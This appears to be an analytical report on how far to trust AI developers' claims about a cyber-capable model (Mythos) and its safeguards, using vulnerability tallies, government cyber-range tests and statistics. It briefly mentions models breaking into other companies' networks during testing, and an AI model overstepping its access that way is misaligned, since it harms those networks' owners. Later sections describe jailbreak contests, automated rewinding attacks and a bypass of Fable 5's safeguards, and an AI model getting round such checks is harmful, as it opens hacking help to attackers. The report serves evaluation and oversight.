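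The NSA was apparently willing to use a supplier that its parent department had blacklisted, so it must have taken the claim seriously. In April it may have thought only that the claim was worth checking, since an agency responsible for secret networks would want to know what Mythos could do to them even if it suspected hype. The June reports are stronger evidence, because an agency that had already tried the model and found it ordinary would have had little reason to keep the company's engineers on site. But they are evidence about how good Mythos is, and provide almost none about why Anthropic described it as it did.

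How much Anthropic gave up is also uncertain. It planned to charge its partners once their free credits ran out, and within about two months it had put a model of the same class on general sale. If it lacked the computing power to serve everyone, it lost even less by waiting. The Wall Street Journal reported that the government opposed wider access to Mythos because of a shortage of computing power. Anthropic answered in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* that "Compute is not a constraint". A company in Anthropic's position would say so either way, since a shortage would make its restraint look less generous, but nobody has published figures that contradict it.

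A reputation for making dangerous models can also hurt a developer commercially. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department issued the June order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Anthropic's own warnings may not have prompted the order. Still, a company that tells a government its product threatens national security has to expect the government to act, and a company with purely commercial motives would have to take that risk into account.

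### How much to believe a claim the seller would make anyway

Anthropic had reasons to call Mythos dangerous if it was, and some even if it wasn't. A claim that a seller would make whether or not it was true is weak evidence, however confidently the seller makes it.

This example uses invented numbers. Before hearing from the developer, an official thinks a new model has a 30% chance of being a large advance. A developer with a large advance will announce it 90% of the time. How much the announcement should change the official's estimate depends on how often a developer without a large advance would make the same announcement. The table gives the results for 100 models, 30 of which are large advances.

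| Chance of the claim when the model is not a large advance | True claims | False claims | Share of claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27 (90% of 30) | 21 (30% of 70) | 27 ÷ 48 = 56% |
| 80% | 27 (90% of 30) | 56 (80% of 70) | 27 ÷ 83 = 33% |

The announcement raises the official's belief from 30% to 56% if it comes from the more restrained developer, but only to 33% if it comes from the other. The difference comes from how much more likely each developer is to make the claim when it is true than when it is false. The more restrained developer is three times as likely (90 ÷ 30), while the other is barely more likely (90 ÷ 80). If a developer is equally likely to make the claim either way, the official should ignore the announcement.

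The false claims in the table include those made by developers who have fooled themselves, as LeCun alleged, as well as those made as advertising. Nobody knows the true percentages for any real company, and even people who have followed Anthropic for years would give very different estimates for it. That explains much of the disagreement between Newport and Wiblin. Both were reading the same announcement, but Newport thought an AI company would say such things about almost any new model.

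A developer's claim is easier to believe if the developer does something that a company with an ordinary model could not afford to do. Withholding Mythos is not a very good example, despite what it may have cost Anthropic, because a company with an ordinary model would give up little by keeping it off the market. The sacrifice Wiblin describes is therefore large only if one already accepts that Mythos was remarkable.

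Letting outsiders test the model is better evidence, because it poses little risk to an honest developer and is likely to expose a false claim. Anthropic allowed a considerable amount of outside testing. Its partners included Google and Microsoft, which have their own AI products and skilled security teams, although both also sell Anthropic's models through their clouds. British and American government testers also had access, and AISI judged Mythos substantially more capable at cyberattack than anything it had tested before. A company whose model had no notable new abilities probably wouldn't have invited these testers. The claims are therefore unlikely to be mere advertising, though they could still be exaggerated.

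The critics have a stronger case about what Anthropic left out. Khlaaf, Schneier and Lie asked for the rate of false alarms, from which readers could have judged how much skilled human work went into the successes. Anthropic could have published it without giving attackers much help. Leaving it out doesn't prove that the rate was bad, but it is the sort of omission we would expect if the advertising explanation were right.

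A customer that can run several models on the same job relies less on developers' claims and has less need to guess at their motives. US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations on computer networks, is building systems that let its operators switch between models from any supplier. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, told Axios that this includes models made in China. But a customer needs people who can design a fair comparison, and many civilian agencies may not have them.

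### Paying developers to advise on risk

The Pentagon's 2025 contracts gave developers another way to influence what their customer believes about danger. According to paperwork obtained by The Intercept, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to help inform the department's strategy on frontier AI. The work included "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies would predict the dangers future models might bring. Google would also brief officials on how adversaries use AI and lead seminars on using it responsibly.

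The department could also give the companies datasets for testing models on military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. A developer could therefore learn the department's plans, tell it which risks to worry about, and then offer it a model that addressed those risks. The department later added more items to the contracts, but the government blacked out their descriptions before releasing the documents.

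Khlaaf told The Intercept that letting companies report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. She called it a "subversion of democratic processes" for companies to decide questions of risk on which lives depend. In her view, the forecasts so far have included little evidence and have focused on risks that suit the industry, such as an AI arms race. She also doubted that the companies were competent to advise on safeguards, since OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing.

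Anthropic's Mythos announcement gives some support to her point about favoured risks. In it, the company presented the model's abilities as one more reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology", and offered to help governments assess the dangers. The advice may be sound, but following it would send money to American AI developers, including Anthropic.

The contracts give a reason to ask the developers anyway. They state that frontier AI companies have a clear view of the next wave of models and can help the department "avoid strategic surprise". This is a strong argument, because much of the relevant knowledge exists nowhere else. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that people at the large AI companies work with models that the public has not yet seen. No independent assessor could have warned about Astra before OpenAI did in August. Even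 the break-ins that Khlaaf cited became known because the companies disclosed them.

Her objection is strongest against letting the developers decide what the risks mean for the department. The Pentagon could instead ask them for the full test results, access to the version without safeguards, and the names of the tests that the model failed, then have its own staff or an outside body judge the risk. Having four rival advisers also helps, because Google has a strong incentive to point out a weakness in OpenAI's forecast. But rivalry doesn't help where the companies' interests coincide, and all four would gain if the department concluded that it needed more frontier AI.

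### The incentive to play danger down

Developers often have more to gain by saying that a model is not dangerous. Finding that a model has crossed a threshold can delay its release while the company strengthens safeguards, and customers may buy from a competitor in the meantime. In April, while the White House was still negotiating over Mythos, Axios found that OpenAI was quickly approaching federal, state and foreign government offices with GPT-5.4-Cyber.

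A developer can get a reassuring result without falsifying anything. It can stop testing early, choose tasks that are poor stand-ins for the real danger, or treat a worrying score as inconclusive, and each decision may be defensible. Reassuring claims also get less scrutiny than alarming ones. Dozens of experts critically examined Anthropic's claims about Mythos, but few people outside the company will spend a week checking a system card's claim that a model fell below a threshold. The arithmetic in the invented example applies here too. A report of "below the threshold" should reassure nobody if the developer would have made it almost regardless of what its model could do.

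There is little public evidence that developers have given in to this pressure, partly because they would have every reason to hide it. Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, wrote in a post that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (cited in Fortune, 2026). His charge deserves weight because he had worked there and was giving up his job. But he was describing the company's priorities and did not identify a model whose dangers it had understated. OpenAI has also acted against its commercial interest, for example by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after disappointing safety tests.

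Pressure to sound less alarming can also come from concerns unrelated to sales. In April 2026, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, asked industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric, according to Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*. AI executives were facing personal attacks at the time, which gave him a reason to ask. Even so, an employee drafting a warning about a new model might soften it in response.

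A developer selling to a security agency has reason to overstate both what its model can do and how well the safeguards work, because it does best if the agency believes the model would be dangerous in an enemy's hands and safe in the agency's own. In April, Anthropic's case for restricting Mythos Preview depended on people believing the model was powerful. By June, when a model of the same class went on general sale, the company also needed people to believe in its safeguards.

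## Checking a claim that a model is dangerous

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it made claims that outsiders could partly check. Anthropic wrote that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, many of them critical, "in every major operating system and every major web browser". That is true only if the flaws are real, many of them are severe, and there are thousands of them. Anthropic also claimed that Mythos could turn flaws into working attacks, called exploits, and that it was far better than earlier models at both finding flaws and exploiting them.

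Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. An attacker needs both, while a defender mostly wants the first. Much of the argument about Mythos arose because some people were talking about finding flaws and others about exploiting them.

### What Anthropic reported in April

Mythos scored close to the maximum on nearly all existing cybersecurity tests, according to *Section 3*, a third-party summary of the system card's chapter on hacking. Tests can't show how good a model is once it scores that high, so Anthropic turned to real software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the company's technical post, gives a second reason for the switch. A model may pass a test built on known flaws by remembering the answers from its training data, which it can't do with flaws that nobody has found.

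The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment, asked Mythos in a short prompt to find a security flaw, and let it work. They ran many copies at once, each on a different file, starting with the files that the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy of Mythos then read each report and threw out the trivial ones. Human specialists checked the most severe flaws before Anthropic reported them to the software's maintainers.

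The clearest results were about exploits. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic had given Claude Opus 4.6 flaws in one component of the Firefox browser to exploit, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos, it produced 181 working exploits. They also ran their models on about 7,000 starting points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst failure each model could cause on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 got no higher than the third level, which it reached once. On ten targets, Mythos reached the fifth level, at which an attacker controls the program.

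Carlini and colleagues included some less flattering details, such as Mythos's failure to build a working exploit for a serious flaw it had found in a program that keeps cloud customers' systems apart. The run that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $50. The researchers warned against making much of that price, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The full search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000.

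Outsiders could check very little of this in April, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes of some of its findings. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a document. If Anthropic later releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the same text in April. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. This is a good way to stop a company from inventing its evidence afterwards, but readers need the documents themselves to judge whether the findings are correct.

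### From 198 reports to thousands

Anthropic extrapolated its claim of "thousands" of severe flaws from 198 of Mythos's reports that its contractors had reviewed by hand. The contractors gave the same severity rating as Mythos in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. If that rate held, Carlini and colleagues wrote, the remaining reports would include more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

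A sample of 198 reports is big enough to estimate the agreement rate for the whole collection. If Anthropic had picked the 198 at random and found 89% agreement, the true rate would probably be between 84% and 93%. That range would barely change whether the collection held two thousand reports or twenty thousand.

But Anthropic sent the most severe reports to the human checkers first instead of picking at random. This was sensible, since those flaws most needed fixing, but the checked reports could differ from the unchecked ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 5,000 reports, and that the model's rating is right for 90% of the 500 most alarming and for 50% of the other 4,500. Checkers who reviewed only reports from the top 500 would report 90% agreement, while the true figure for all the reports would be (450 + 2,250) ÷ 5,000, or 54%. Checking more of the top 500 would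 make the company more confident in the 90% figure without bringing it any closer to 54%.

Six weeks later, on 22 May, Anthropic reported that Mythos had found 6,202 flaws in open-source software that it rated high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic's staff, had assessed 1,752 of them, a larger batch than in April. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real flaws but confirmed only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Because Mythos had rated the whole batch high or critical, the checkers' ratings could have matched its ratings exactly in at most 62.4% of cases, or 69% if false alarms are excluded. Both figures are well below the 89% exact agreement reported in April.

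Worst-first selection, a change of reviewers, or a change in the software under review could explain the drop, and Anthropic has not published enough to tell these apart. Whatever the cause, the April rate was a poor guide to the next 1,752 reports, and a reader could have seen in April that it might turn out to be one.

In May, Anthropic projected about 3,900 severe flaws by applying the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 reports. This projection is based on checks of more than a quarter of the reports, a much larger share than before, but it also assumes that the unchecked reports resemble the checked ones.

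### What the critics asked for

In April, the critics mainly asked for the false-positive rate, the share of reported flaws that are not real. Carlini and colleagues had already given part of an answer. Most of the flaws they described were errors in handling memory, which an automatic checking tool can confirm reliably, and they had found no false alarms in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. A buyer can learn little from this about flaws that no tool can confirm, such as a mistake in the rules about who may see a file.

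The critics were right to ask for the missing false-positive rate, and the May figures favoured Anthropic. Of the 1,752 reports, 165 (9.4%) were wrong. Cloudflare, an Anthropic partner that handles a large share of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers.

Heidy Khlaaf had also wanted a comparison with existing security tools. The April post compared Mythos only with Anthropic's earlier models. One could reply that the age of the flaws provides an implicit comparison. A 27-year-old flaw survived in OpenBSD despite decades of review, and a 16-year-old flaw survived in FFmpeg, which is among the most heavily tested programs in the world. This shows that older methods had missed these flaws, but not what those methods would have found with another $20,000 of spending.

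Differences in spending make it much harder to check a claim that a model is dangerous. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the severe flaws that 21 large organisations disclosed and found that the total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The timing fits the arrival of a powerful new model, but it also fits a sudden rise in spending, because Anthropic was giving its partners free use of Mythos and OpenAI was funding a similar programme. A fair test would give Mythos and an older tool the same code and the same budget, but nobody has published one.

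The nearest thing to it came from curl, a program for transferring data that is built into a vast number of devices. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, so any flaw Mythos found would be one the others had missed. Mythos reported five flaws. According to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, three were false alarms, one was a bug with no security consequences, and one was a real vulnerability, which Epoch AI described as low in severity. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, saw no evidence that Mythos was more advanced at finding problems than the earlier tools.

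Stenberg's verdict carries weight because he knows the code and had nothing to sell. But curl is an unusual case, because people and machines have searched it so thoroughly that even an excellent tool may find almost nothing. Mozilla, by contrast, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The flaws were very likely real, since Mozilla's engineers spent time fixing them, but outsiders can't tell whether they searched equally hard both times.

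Other critics argued that smaller models could do the same work. The startup AISLE reported that some small, freely downloadable models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. In June, Bruce Schneier went further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), writing that the common belief that Mythos was superior at finding vulnerabilities was "just not true".

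AISLE's result is weaker than it sounds, because recognising a flaw is easier than finding one. Anthropic had already announced which programs contained the showcased flaws and roughly what was wrong with them, whereas a search starts with a whole program and no hint that anything is wrong. A model that flags half of all sound code as dangerous would also "recognise" many real flaws. To settle the matter, someone would have to run the small models on entire programs and count the flaws they found and the false alarms they raised.

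Still, AISLE and Schneier were right to doubt that Mythos had a new ability. Anthropic itself said in April that Opus 4.6 had found severe flaws almost everywhere its researchers looked. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that how much better Mythos would be on a fixed budget was unclear. It thought Mythos's advantage was more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious.

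### What the maintainers confirmed

The people who maintain a program are the best judges of a flaw in it. They know how people use the software, whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, and whether they had already found the problem. They also have to fix the flaw, so they have no reason to accept a false report.

The maintainers' verdicts came slowly at first. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Schneier thought there was "something fishy" about how few had been fixed, and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic had already given its reasons in the update he was criticising. Most of the reports were still within the usual 90 days that maintainers get before a flaw becomes public. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Others, many of them volunteers, were overwhelmed,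 and a few had asked Anthropic to slow down.

Those reasons are believable, and a flaw can be real even if nobody has had time to fix it. The low number of patches in May was therefore weak evidence against Mythos, but it was also a reason for outsiders to wait before accepting the total.

Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, looked again about five months after the April announcement. By then Anthropic counted 26,153 findings of all severities. Only 2,736 had reached its public ledger, and their status was as follows:

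| Status in Anthropic's ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to the maintainer, not confirmed as fixed | 2,096 |
| Withdrawn | 245 |
| Fixed | 202 |
| Listed but apparently not yet reported | 191 |
| Duplicate | 2 |

Garrity doubted Anthropic's claim that over 91% of its findings were real because more findings had been withdrawn than fixed. The doubt is reasonable, but the comparison is a little unfair because withdrawals will tend to come first. Anthropic can withdraw a report as soon as someone shows it to be mistaken, while a fix may take a volunteer weeks. The 245 withdrawals are 9% of the ledger, and that share could stay about the same or rise a good deal, depending on how many of the 2,096 reports still waiting are withdrawn.

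His result on severity is harder to explain away. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers may sometimes play down flaws in their own work. But the outside firms had also lowered the severity ratings of many reports in May, so Mythos seems to regularly overrate the severity of what it finds. This weakens Epoch AI's view, formed before these figures existed, that judging severity was one of the model's strengths. An agency that used Mythos to decide which of its own systems to repair first would need people to check the order.

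A rough calculation suggests that the claim of "thousands" would still hold under the maintainers' stricter standard. If Claude had rated as severe every flaw that the maintainers rated as severe, then the maintainers upheld 51.3 ÷ 91.5, or 56%, of Claude's severe ratings. Removing the 9.4% of the 6,202 reports from May that were false alarms, and keeping 56% of the rest, leaves about 3,100 severe flaws. The estimate again assumes that the reviewed findings are typical, and it covers what Mythos had found by late May, not what it had found when Anthropic first used the word "thousands".

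Garrity also found that Anthropic's records were inconsistent. Its dashboard showed 421 findings as patched, while the ledger showed 202 as fixed. He suspected that AI had helped compile the ledger and that nobody had reviewed it properly. A company that asks the public to wait for its evidence ought to keep better records of it, though these mistakes don't make the flaws any less real. The word "every" in the claim about operating systems and browsers has been the hardest part to verify, because Anthropic would not name many of the products with unpatched flaws.

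### What AISI's ten attempts can establish

AISI, which tests models for the British government, tried Mythos Preview on its own tasks. The first set contained self-contained puzzles in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. A 70-task version of the set that AISI described in July contained only eight expert-level puzzles.

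The second test was a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which a model tries to carry out a whole attack. AISI's range, The Last Ones, represents a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

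The range was easier than a real target in several ways. Mythos began with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and actions that would have set off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once inside. It would not say whether the model could do the same to a well-defended one. However, the test may also have understated the model's ability, because Mythos was still making progress when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, and AISI expected it to do better with a higher limit.

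AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show that the new checkpoint was twice as good as the old one, or that GPT-5.5 had matched the old one.

A model's true success rate is the share of attempts it would complete if AISI could run the test thousands of times. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of it. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, which leaves out the rates that would make the observed result very surprising. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the interval runs from about 7% to about 65%. The chance of 3 or more successes would be under 2.5% if the true rate were below that range, as would the chance of 3 or fewer if it were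 above.

| Model on The Last Ones | Completed | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint tested | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The intervals for the two Mythos checkpoints overlap widely, but that doesn't rule out a difference between them. One checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. If they were equally good, chance would split the nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time, which is too often to support a firm conclusion. AISI would need about 40 attempts with each model to distinguish a 30% success rate from a 60% one with reasonable confidence.

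The headline result, 3 completions of the range in 10 attempts when Opus 4.6 had none, could also be due to chance. If the two models had been equally good, all three successes would still have gone to the same model about 21% of the time. Nor do the equal scores of GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos checkpoint establish that those two were equally good, since one could have had a true success rate of 15% and the other 50%.

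One success is enough to show that a model can complete a task, as Mythos did with The Last Ones. For a government deciding how worried to be, that may matter more than the exact success rate, because an attacker who fails can try again.

The step averages reflect how far failed attempts got, which the completion counts leave out. Under pass-or-fail scoring, an attempt that fails at step 30 counts the same as one that fails at step 3. The average gap of six steps, over ten attempts with each model, is therefore better evidence that Mythos was ahead of Opus 4.6 than the gap between three completions and none. AISI also published a chart of each model's average progress, with the best and worst attempts marked.

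The averages also have weaknesses, partly because the steps are not equally hard. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses AISI's data, describes the 32 steps as a single chain grouped into nine milestones, so one difficult step can hold up every attempt that reaches it. An average can also hide the difference between complete and failed attempts. Mythos's ten attempts averaged 22 steps, for a total of 220. The three complete attempts account for 96 of these, which leaves 124 for the other seven, or about 18 each. When Mythos failed, it got only slightly further on average than Opus 4.6 did, so its advantage came largely from the three attempts it completed.

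The newer checkpoint was probably better than the older one, although the earlier result of 6 of 10 against 3 of 10 could not show it. There is better evidence from AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The older checkpoint could not complete it. The newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had done so before. Epoch AI, combining about fifteen cybersecurity tests, also placed the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April well ahead of an earlier internal one.

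### Which claims held up, and how long the lead lasted

Anthropic's claim about exploits has the strongest support. Epoch AI estimated that the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend in such skills, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the tests behind these estimates came from the developers, and Anthropic had supported the creation of two of the most demanding ones. But AISI, a separate source, got results that pointed the same way. Exploits were also Anthropic's greatest worry. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's skill at building complete attacks as one of the main reasons for holding it back.

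The claim that Mythos finds large numbers of real flaws has also held up, since about nine in ten of the checked reports were genuine. Its severity ratings were too high, and a leap in finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them, remains unproven. Nobody has shown that Mythos could break into a well-defended network, though Anthropic's April evidence was mainly about software flaws, not whole networks.

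How long Mythos stayed ahead depends on the version and the test. GPT-5.5 appeared the same month and scored very close to the early version of Mythos Preview on several tests. Some of those tests had become too easy to show a difference between the two models. For example, Mythos solved all six of AISI's longest puzzles on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. People who said in the spring that OpenAI had already caught up were often relying on results like these, or on comparisons with the early version.

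On harder tests, Claude Mythos models kept their lead over other companies' models into the summer. In a test by the consultancy Booz Allen, reported in The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, a Claude Mythos model scored 80, and the next best were xAI's Grok-4.5 with 49 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 46. The gap was much smaller on CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated attacks made by the security company Irregular, where Mythos Preview had scored 29% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27%.

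The lead was over by September at the latest, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 59% on CyScenarioBench, twice the Mythos Preview score. AISI also spent five months building Zero Energy, a range much harder than its earlier ones, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards switched off, solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

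A small sample is enough here. Twelve successes in twelve attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 100%, so the true success rate is almost certainly high. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Mythos 5 did not complete AISI's hardest cyber range; it is the June successor to Mythos Preview and only modestly better at hacking. Anthropic had newer models by then, so this result does not show how its best model compares with OpenAI's.

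For most governments, the more important date is when anyone could get a similar model. In July AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best freely downloadable models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. In December AISI found that a Chinese model, whose developer had released its weights in November, matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges. The head start that Anthropic had wanted to give defenders lasted about five months against the best commercial rival and about seven against a model that anyone can download.

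## Checking a claim that safeguards work

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and sold the same model to the public, with the safeguards, as Claude Fable 5. The case for selling it to the public depended on those safeguards. Three days later, after researchers at Amazon had found a way past them, the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw both models.

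Fable 5's main protection has two stages. A program screens all traffic by monitoring the model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to a classifier, which helps decide whether to block the exchange. A blocked request usually goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, so the user still gets an answer.

### What Anthropic claimed at launch

Anthropic concluded in its system card for the two models that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the order, reported "thousands of hours in total" of testing. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unblocks most or all hacking tasks at once.

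The largest test in the card was a public contest with rewards for jailbreaking Opus 4.8, fitted with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. Contestants made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimated took roughly 1,000 hours, and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked for a single task. A private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. The contestants could not automate their attacks through Anthropic's programming interface, or rewind a conversation after a block and try again.

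Some professional testers got further. Within hours, AISI found a jailbreak that worked for single questions about hacking. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably complete a long one. They were still testing when Fable 5 went on sale, and warned that the time they had spent did not show how strong its safeguards were compared with other models'. Trajectory Labs, a private testing company, got Opus 4.8 with Fable-style safeguards to exploit a flaw in Firefox, and needed five days to adapt that attack to the launch version. Another company, 10a Labs, tried for about 20 hours to get ransomware written, but failed.

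Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could rewind. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. Anthropic chose the tasks and ran the test, but a gap that wide is good evidence that the new protections were stronger than the old ones.

"No universal jailbreak" means that these testers had not found one by a certain date. One may still exist, and Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually. The claim also doesn't rule out narrower jailbreaks, several of which are in the card, and a criminal who wants one piece of ransomware needs only a jailbreak that works for ransomware.

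Jailbreak resistance therefore depends on how much skill and time an attacker needs, and on what the attacker gains by succeeding. Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". That claim is specific enough to be useful, and AISI's partial success in two or three days did not refute it, but left little margin. This level of resistance may be enough to discourage an ordinary criminal, but a foreign intelligence service can spend several days on an attack.

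### From Amazon's report to the lifting of the controls

Amazon's researchers found the bypass within two days of the launch, and the company told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass on 11 June during a White House call about something else. Officials sent him to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including other companies' models. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little reason to invent a problem.

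The next day, the government phoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model, even inside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

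On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5 (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies could then use Mythos 5, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

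### Why the government acted

Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. In the same report, an unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic's response to the problem. David Sacks, an administration adviser, said Amodei had refused to act, according to Fortune (2026). Sacks also denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and had received no details in the first call. An unnamed official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said the government had run its own tests.

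Anthropic described a narrow bypass that exposed a few minor flaws, all already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the company had left out of its first statement. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, and all eight could do it.

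Some outsiders agreed. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had advised the government, to review Amazon's report, and she thought the abilities it described were vital to defenders. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that about 100 security professionals, including Moussouris, had signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls. The signatories argued that other companies' models could review code for flaws in much the same way. The argument seemed sound to people who know the field, but Moussouris is the only signatory reported to have read Amazon's findings.

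Others suspected that the order was political leverage. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted speculation that the government had singled Anthropic out after declaring it a supply-chain risk. The Decoder saw the order as an assertion of state control over AI. Other developers received no such order for models that could find the same flaws, which is suspicious. By the end of the talks, Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to its models, dedicated staff and computing power. However, Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. OpenAI was holding back GPT-5.6 at the same time, and released it first to a small group at the government's request.

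The government may also have had a security reason unrelated to the bypass. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 even launched. Anthropic had given about 50 more organisations access to Mythos Preview, and the administration suspected one of them of ties to China. If the report is right, the bypass may have given the government an occasion to impose controls that the NSA already wanted.

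Much of the evidence that could settle the argument is out of public reach.

| Evidence | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Amazon's report on the bypass | Unpublished; Anthropic and Moussouris have described it |
| The order of 12 June | The government did not publish it, but Bloomberg obtained a copy and Mayer Brown has analysed its legal grounds |
| The government's own tests | Unpublished and possibly classified; known through an unnamed official quoted by Axios |
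| Anthropic's tests of other models | Anthropic published the results and the models' names, but outsiders cannot repeat the tests without Amazon's report |
| The government's motive | Sacks's denial is on the record; most other accounts come from unnamed people |

On the technical question, Anthropic's account has better support. If the bypass opened everything the model could do, as claimed, that would come close to refuting "no universal jailbreak", but nobody has published evidence that it did. The government also let Fable 5 return after Anthropic added a classifier aimed at the one behaviour in Amazon's report, which would have been an odd fix if the safeguards had failed completely. The government's motive is much harder to judge. A legal expert told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", but officials can stretch the law out of fear as easily as to gain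 leverage.

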